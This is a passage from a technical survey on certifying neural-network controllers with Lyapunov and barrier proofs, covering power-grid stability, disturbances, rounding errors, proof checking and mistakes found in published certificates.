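The simplest version, DC optimal power flow, treats the flow on each line as a linear function of the power that enters and leaves the grid. With a ReLU network, the whole calculation is piecewise linear. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) uses α,β-CROWN to check flow limits in this setting. The limits must hold even after the loss of any single component, a standard requirement called N-1 security.

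The full AC equations are harder because they contain products that are difficult to bound when the voltage and angle ranges are wide. The power that flows between two points depends on both voltages multiplied together and by a sine or cosine of the difference between their phase angles. Earlier researchers had reported that the worst line overload was computationally challenging to find even on a test grid with 39 buses (the junctions where lines, generators and loads meet). *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022) therefore studies a simpler question, how far a network's predictions can be from the power-flow equations. It relaxes both the ReLU neurons and the quadratic equations into one semidefinite program and reports much tighter bounds than the commercial solver Gurobi.

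GenBaB, the branching method of Shi, Jin and colleagues, handles the AC problem more directly by putting the network and the power-flow equations in a single computation graph. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) combines this approach with training. To save time, it uses CROWN's bounds with fixed slopes during training and leaves the slower branching for a final proof.

These proofs cover a single calculation. They can show that a predicted setting respects the limits, but not that the grid reaches this setting or stays stable there, because the graph has no equation for how the grid changes over time.

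### Frequency and transient stability

In an alternating-current grid, all generators must run at the same frequency, normally 50 or 60 hertz. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. Frequency stability means the frequency stays close to its normal value when supply or demand changes. Transient stability means generators and inverters (the electronics that connect batteries and solar panels to the grid) stay synchronized after a large disturbance such as a short circuit.

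Transient stability is a question about a region of attraction. The power that a source sends through a line without resistance is proportional to the sine of its phase angle relative to the other end. Consider a source that has to deliver half of the line's maximum power, with the angle following

δ̇ = 0.5 − sin δ.

The source is in balance at 30 degrees and at 150 degrees. If a short circuit pushes the angle to 140 degrees, the angle returns to 30. If the short circuit pushes it to 160 degrees, the angle keeps growing until it settles at 390 degrees, after the source has slipped a full turn. Real equipment may disconnect during such a slip. A certificate has to show that the state at the end of the fault is still within the limit, which is 150 degrees here.

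#### Controllers that are stable by design

Some learned grid controllers need no verifier, because their structure guarantees stability for any weights. Suppose each generator has inertia M_i, damping D_i and a frequency that differs from normal by ω_i, and let its controller add a power u_i that depends only on ω_i. If the lines have no resistance, the stored energy E of the whole grid satisfies

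Ė = −Σ D_i ω_i² + Σ ω_i u_i(ω_i).

The power exchanged between generators cancels out, so the energy never rises if u_i always has the opposite sign to ω_i. The halving loop's network, −k·ReLU(ω) + k·ReLU(−ω), has this property for every positive k, so training can adjust k freely within that range.

This argument works for a grid of any size, whereas branch-and-bound slows down with each added coordinate. However, it restricts both the controller and the model. If the lines have resistance, the cancellation fails and the designer has to find another Lyapunov function.

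#### Railway substations and a mesh of test points

Liu, Zheng and Lu (2026), in *Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis*, study a system where the cancellation fails. On most electric railways, trains pass through short unpowered gaps between sections supplied by different substations. Newer systems remove the gaps and let several substations feed one continuous overhead line through electronic converters, which must stay synchronized. The line's resistance and the trains' loads rule out a general formula for the energy, so Liu and colleagues train a neural Lyapunov function.

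The controllers themselves are conventional. Each substation uses droop control, which lowers its phase angle when it delivers more power than planned:

τδ̇ + δ = m(P* − P),

where δ is the deviation of the angle from its planned value, P is the power, P* is the planned power and τ and m are constants. The model ignores changes in voltage, so it has one state coordinate per substation, or three to five in total.

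To check that V decreases, the program computes V̇ on a mesh of states and applies a zeroth-order bound around each mesh point. If every state is within h of a mesh point and V̇ changes by at most K per unit of distance, then having V̇ < −Kh at every mesh point ensures that V̇ is negative at every state. The table compares this method with two others. It lists shares of the region of interest, estimated by random sampling.

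| Substations | Neural V, mesh | Neural V, satisfiability solver | Sums of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22 s, 51% | 72 s, 41% | 4 s, 22% |
| 4 | 295 s, 53% | 3,664 s, 46% | 52 s, 30% |
| 5 | 2,361 s, 63% | No result after 13 h | 1,201 s, 48% |

The mesh check is fast partly because it is not rigorous. Liu and colleagues set K = L_V(1 + L_f), where L_V bounds the steepness of V and L_f bounds how quickly the velocity changes from state to state. They estimate L_V from the mesh points alone and L_f from the equilibrium alone, so either value could be too low elsewhere.

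The formula would be unsafe even with exact values. It is correct for the change in V over one discrete step, V(g(x)) − V(x), but in continuous time, how fast V̇ varies also depends on how fast the gradient of V changes, which the formula leaves out. Suppose the closed loop is ẋ = −x and V has the slope 1 + 2 sin(100x) for x between 0.5 and 1. The exact constants are at most 3 and 1, so K is 6. If the mesh points fall where the sine is 1, they are 0.063 apart, h is 0.031 and the threshold is about −0.19. The check passes because V̇ is −3x at every mesh point, which is −1.5 or lower, but halfway between mesh points the slope of V is −1 and V̇ is positive.

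A network trained to be smooth is unlikely to have such an extreme shape, so the reported regions may well be correct, but they are estimates, whereas the satisfiability solver gives proofs. The mesh condition also necessarily fails near the equilibrium, because V̇ is zero at the equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues give no separate argument for those states. The sums-of-squares results have a different weakness, since they apply to a polynomial approximation of the sines.

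Liu and colleagues also tested the systems with real control hardware. A simulator reproduced the converters and the overhead line in real time, while the droop controllers ran on separate circuit boards, as they would in a substation. The team simulated two short circuits for each system, six in total, each lasting half a second or one second. After every fault, the angles started inside the estimated region and returned to their planned values. The tests show that the controllers work on real processors, but six trajectories are weak evidence about the rest of the region.

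#### A microgrid with neural controllers

The closest of these cases to a certified learned grid controller is the microgrid of Zhou and colleagues. It has 50 inverters connected in a branching network without loops. Each has three state coordinates: its phase angle, its frequency and a correction ξ that the neural controller adjusts. The frequency follows

ω⁺ = ω + (T/τ)·(−(ω − ω*) − η(P − P*) + ξ), ξ⁺ = ξ + Tu,

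where T is the time step, ω* is the normal frequency and η sets how strongly the inverter responds to excess power. The network computes u from the inverter's own state and those of its neighbors.

The whole microgrid has 150 state coordinates, but the inequality for an inverter with two neighbors involves only nine of them, plus the disturbance. Training took six rounds of counterexamples, compared with two for the line of vehicles. In a simulated test, the other inverters recovered after a disturbance at the first one.

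The model leaves out much of what makes real grids difficult, including line resistance, changes in voltage and the electronics inside the inverters. Large transmission grids also contain loops and thousands of buses, many with different kinds of equipment, so fewer parts would be alike and the reduction would help less. None of these studies uses branch-and-bound to certify a learned stabilizing controller for a grid of that size.

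## What a certificate does not cover

A certificate proves that every trajectory from the certified region converges or stays safe if the plant follows its equations, the onboard computer runs the controller that the verifier analyzed, the verifier makes no mistake, and the inequalities express what the engineer wants. It does not prove that any of these conditions holds. Each has failed in practice or could easily fail, but engineers have at least a partial remedy for each.

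### The plant and its equations

Wind, wear, changing loads, sensor errors and delays all make a real machine deviate from its equations of motion. Wei and colleagues point out that several earlier methods for learning Lyapunov functions assume exact equations and no disturbance.

Leaving a seemingly minor detail such as a delay out of the model can reverse the conclusion. In the halving loop, the controller acts on the current state. If it acts instead on the state from three steps earlier, each new state is the current one minus half of that older one, and the state oscillates in growing swings. The certificate for x⁺ = 0.5x is still a correct proof, but it does not apply to the delayed system. To cover the delay, the verifier would have to treat the three previous states as extra coordinates, which raises the number of coordinates from one to four.

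#### Plants learned from data

Engineers who lack reliable equations for a plant fit them to measurements. Hu and colleagues (2026) assume that the plant has the form ẋ = AZ(x, u), where Z is a known list of functions, such as x, u and sin x, and A is an unknown matrix. They measure states, inputs and rates of change, then solve for A. If the list contains every term in the true plant, and the measurements are exact and varied enough to determine A, the fitted equation is the true one and the certificate holds for the true plant. Extra terms in the list do no harm. For noisy measurements, Hu and colleagues require the certificate to hold for every model consistent with the data.

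A term missing from the plant model can invalidate the certificate. Suppose the true plant is ẋ = x + u + 5x³, and an engineer fits ẋ = ax + bu to measurements taken at x = 0.1. The cubic term is 5 percent as large as x there, so the fit gives ẋ = 1.05x + u. With u = −2x, the fitted closed loop is ẋ = −0.95x, and V = x² certifies the interval from −0.5 to 0.5. The true closed loop is ẋ = −x + 5x³, which pushes every state above about 0.447 away from the equilibrium.

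A neural network that replaces the equations has no list of terms to inspect, but the engineer can measure its error at test states. Bounding the error between those states requires a limit on how fast it can change, called a Lipschitz bound. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work that used such bounds to connect a learned model to a formal proof. If the error is at most 0.01 at every test state and changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, and no state is more than 0.02 from a test state, the error is at most 0.05 everywhere. On the interval from −1 to 1, this takes 50 test states. A grid with the same spacing in six coordinates has about 16 billion. The limit also has to hold for the real plant, which measurements at separate points cannot prove.

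#### Between time steps

A discrete-time certificate covers the state only at the sampling times. Suppose a two-dimensional state circles the equilibrium once during each one-second step while its distance from the equilibrium halves. The sampled dynamics are x⁺ = 0.5x, so a trajectory starting at (0, 0.9) is at (0, 0.45) after one second and (0, 0.225) after two. During the first second, x₁ reaches about 0.76. If the safe set requires x₁ to stay between −0.5 and 0.5, a discrete-time barrier proof succeeds even though the trajectory leaves the set.

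Convergence is less vulnerable than safety to movement between samples. For ordinary equations of motion, this movement shrinks to zero as the sampled states and inputs approach their equilibrium values. For safety, the engineer can tighten the limits by the distance the plant can cover in one step. For a quadrotor that moves at up to 4 meters per second and updates its input every 0.01 seconds, that distance is about 4 centimeters.

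The discrete equation may be an approximation. The path-tracking model, for example, multiplies the current velocity by the step length, as if the velocity stayed constant. For ẋ = x + u, with u = −2x held for 1.2 seconds, this approximation gives x⁺ = −0.2x, which converges quickly, but the exact solution is x⁺ = −1.32x, which diverges. With a step of 0.1 seconds, the approximate and exact factors are 0.9 and 0.895, a difference small enough to treat as a disturbance.

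### Certificates that allow for disturbances

Let w be a disturbance that can change at every step, so that the next state depends on both x and w. In their tutorial, Li and colleagues replace the decrease condition with

V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w),

where ψ(w) limits how much the disturbance can add to V. The condition must hold at every state in the box with V ≤ ρ and for every disturbance with ψ(w) ≤ ν, and the next state must stay in the box. If ν ≤ κρ, no trajectory leaves the certified set, because V at the next state is at most (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ.

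For the halving loop with a disturbance, x⁺ = 0.5x + w, take V = x², κ = 0.1 and ρ = 1. The condition becomes

(0.5x + w)² ≤ 0.9x² + ψ(w),

and the smallest ψ that satisfies it for every x is 1.385w². This must be at most κρ = 0.1, so the certificate covers disturbances of up to about 0.27 in either direction. The true limit is 0.5, since a state at 1 moves to 0.5 + w and must not pass 1.

The gap comes from the choice of κ. The table repeats the calculation for other values of κ. When |w| is at most 0.1, the certificate guarantees that the state eventually settles within the distance of the equilibrium shown in the last column.

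| κ | Smallest ψ(w) | Largest disturbance covered | Final distance if \|w\| ≤ 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.385w² | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 1.556w² | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 2w² | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 6w² | 0.34 | 0.29 |

Both results are exact at κ = 0.5. A smaller κ understates how strongly the loop pulls the state back, while a larger one leaves so little slack that even a small disturbance requires a large ψ. An engineer who has proved a certificate with a conservative κ may therefore get a much better disturbance limit from the same V by trying other values.

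The same condition can cover sensor errors. If the halving controller acts on x + e instead of x, the next state shifts by −0.5e, so a certificate for disturbances of up to 0.5 covers measurement errors of up to 1. Normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so it needs a probabilistic guarantee.

The verifier has to check every combination of state and disturbance, so each component of the disturbance w adds a dimension to the box. A six-state quadrotor with two wind components therefore needs an eight-dimensional box, the same as an eight-state quadrotor without wind.

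Wei and colleagues avoid the extra dimensions in continuous time. They assume that the disturbance adds to the rate of change through a known matrix G and that its size is at most ε(x), a limit that can vary with the state. The worst disturbance then pushes in the direction in which V rises fastest, which gives

V̇ ≤ ∇V(x)·f(x, π(x)) + ‖∇V(x)G‖ε(x).

For the system ẋ = −x + d with |d| ≤ 0.1 and V = x², V̇ is at most −2x² + 0.2|x| for every allowed d. This bound is negative whenever |x| exceeds 0.1, so the state converges to the interval |x| ≤ 0.1 but need not reach the equilibrium at 0. If the disturbance is instead at most 0.1|x|, as when the coefficient of x is wrong by 10 percent, V̇ is at most −1.8x² and the state still converges to 0. Model errors that vanish at the equilibrium are therefore less harmful than a disturbance that persists there, such as a steady wind.

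### Rounding

Computers round numbers after almost every operation, so the order of the operations can change the result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. In double precision with downward rounding, adding first loses the 1 and gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1.

Rounding errors can make a verifier accept a box it should reject. If the true upper bound on F is 10⁻⁹ but the program computes −10⁻⁹, it discards the box without having proved anything about it. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) reports that such errors can invalidate a verifier's guarantees, and that someone who can change a network's design or weights can make CROWN return wrong results. A verifier can avoid this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

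A certificate may also fail to cover rounding in the controller itself. Careful rounding in the verifier gives correct bounds for a network that computes with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds too, and parallel hardware may change the order of its additions from run to run. Szász and colleagues prove that bounds on the exact output need not contain the deployed network's output. In the sum above, a verifier that subtracts first gets 1 as both the lower and upper bound, but a computer that adds first gets 0. They also built networks whose behavior changes with the precision or order of the arithmetic, and all the verifiers they tested failed to detect this. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help unless the controller used it too. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors have a known limit, as a possible solution.

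Those networks were constructed deliberately, so they matter most when the engineer does not trust the supplier of the controller. For a controller trained in good faith, a disturbance certificate can cover the rounding error if someone bounds the error's size. An error of 10⁻⁶ in the halving controller's output moves the next state by 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the loop then settles within 10⁻⁶ of the equilibrium.

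Rounding matters more for the proof near the equilibrium, where the margin in F shrinks to zero. The neural V of Yang and colleagues contains the difference between a network's outputs at x and at x*. If both outputs lie between 1 and 2, single precision can change each by up to 6 × 10⁻⁸. A margin of 0.65x² is smaller than this error when x is within about 0.0003 of the equilibrium, so the computed sign of F is unreliable there. In double precision, that distance is about 10⁻⁸.

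Current tools differ in how they handle rounding. According to the developers' descriptions that Kaulen and colleagues collected for the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN uses 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, and PyRAT maintains soundness in floating point. Szász and colleagues know of no method that is sound when the order of operations varies unpredictably.

The competition is a weak test for such errors. The organizers generally do not know the right answers in advance, so they usually penalize a false proof only if another program finds a counterexample. They also evaluate counterexamples with ordinary software that rounds, so a proof about the exact network and a counterexample from the rounded one can both be correct. More recent research addresses the rounded computation directly, including *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness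 Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

### Proofs that a second program can check

A verifier with perfect arithmetic could still contain bugs. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) says that proving a mature verifier correct is close to infeasible, because it is a complex library that runs on several platforms. Instead, the verifier can record its proof in enough detail for a small separate program, a proof checker, to confirm each step. Engineers then need to verify only the checker, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains.

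*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes a method for producing and checking proofs of a verifier's results on networks with piecewise linear parts. Each proof is a tree that follows the verifier's case splits. The checker confirms that the root matches the original problem, then checks the reasoning at every node. If rounding led the verifier to a wrong conclusion, the check fails at a particular leaf and the user gets a warning. A satisfiability solver with sound arithmetic can then solve that leaf again, and if it also produces a proof, that proof can replace the faulty part.

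The checker itself must be reliable. The one built into the verifier Marabou uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors remain possible. Researchers have also developed a certified proof checker for neural-network verification, which *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* describes as the first.

The record of a Lyapunov proof by domain splitting could be little more than a list of the splits. The search in the halving loop ended with 16 leaves, each of them an interval. A checker would confirm that these intervals cover the range from −1 to 1, then recompute the bound on each in exact fractions, without rounding. On [1/2, 1], for example, the linear bound is −39x/40 + 61/160, and its largest value is −17/160.

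The same idea would take a lot of work for the largest proofs. The search for the eight-state quadrotor visited 2.7 billion boxes. Recording whether the program split a box, and along which coordinate, takes four bits, so the full record would take about 1.4 gigabytes, not counting the starting partition. But the checker would have to recompute more than a billion bounds in exact arithmetic, which is slow, and it would need a trusted rule for every sine and product in the plant.

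### Errors in published certificates

The best-documented errors in neural Lyapunov certificates are in the statements researchers gave the verifier to prove, so even a flawless verifier or proof checker would have missed them.

The code behind Wu and colleagues' PVTOL certificate, for example, skipped nearly half of the box. Yang and colleagues reproduced the published results with the faulty code. They also kept the faulty region when they timed α,β-CROWN against the mixed-integer verifier on the PVTOL, so that the comparison would be fair, which means both times are for an incomplete check.

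Adding up the volumes of the boxes that the program examined would have exposed the problem, because the total should equal the volume of the region, and here nearly half was missing. Another test is to draw random states from the region and check that each one lies in an examined box. With ten random states, this test would have had only about a 0.2 percent chance of missing the problem.

The other errors concern the equilibrium, the target state where the system should stay. Li and colleagues (2025) tested the publicly released controllers from an earlier continuous-time method and found that none produced the right input there. In the double integrator, acceleration equals the input, so the input at equilibrium must be 0, but the released controller gave 0.3733, which accelerates the system away. For the Van der Pol oscillator, the controller gave −0.0633 instead of 0. In the path-following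 example of Chang, Roohi and Gao, the network had no constant terms and always gave 0 at equilibrium, although a car has to steer to follow a curved path.

A proof that excludes a neighborhood of the target can succeed despite such an error. Adding 0.02 to the halving controller's output changes the loop to x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.01, which settles at 0.02 instead of 0. V = x² still falls by at least 10 percent per step from every state at least 0.023 from 0, so a check that excludes the states within 0.03 of 0 passes. Evaluating the closed loop once, at x*, would have caught the mistake in all of these controllers.

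Two further tests would catch a wider range of mistakes for little effort. The engineer can give the whole program a certificate known to be false, such as the one for the overpowered motor, and check that it returns a counterexample. The engineer can also simulate the plant with separately written code from states inside the certified region and compute V at every step. If V rises where the proof rules that out, the two programs differ in how they represent the plant, the controller or the formula, or one of them has a numerical error.

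### What the inequalities leave out

A correct certificate may still be of little use, for instance because the certified region is tiny. It may also leave out important safety requirements. A Lyapunov function contains no information about obstacles unless the engineer adds it, and a car can satisfy every stability condition while braking hard enough to injure its passengers.

The engineer can lower ρ until the certified set excludes an obstacle, but this can remove much of the region. Suppose V is the squared distance from the origin and the certified set is the disc of radius 1. A round obstacle of radius 0.1, centered 0.5 to the right of the origin, comes within 0.4 of the origin, so ρ has to fall from 1 to 0.16 and the certified area shrinks by 84 percent. Trajectories from most of the removed states, including those on the opposite side of the origin, may never come near the obstacle.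 A V with differently shaped level sets, or a separate barrier function, might make it possible to certify some of these states. If the obstacle moves, its position has to become part of the state.

An answer of "unknown" is evidence of neither danger nor safety. Even the halving loop gets this answer when V = x² and no states near the equilibrium are exempt. In other cases, one of the unproved boxes may contain a small violation.

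The location of the boxes left on the stack often helps in choosing the next step. If they are all near the equilibrium, the likely cause is the vanishing margin, and analyzing that neighborhood separately may complete the proof. If they are elsewhere, the bounds may be too loose or the inequality may be false, and a gradient search inside those boxes is the quickest way to look for a counterexample.
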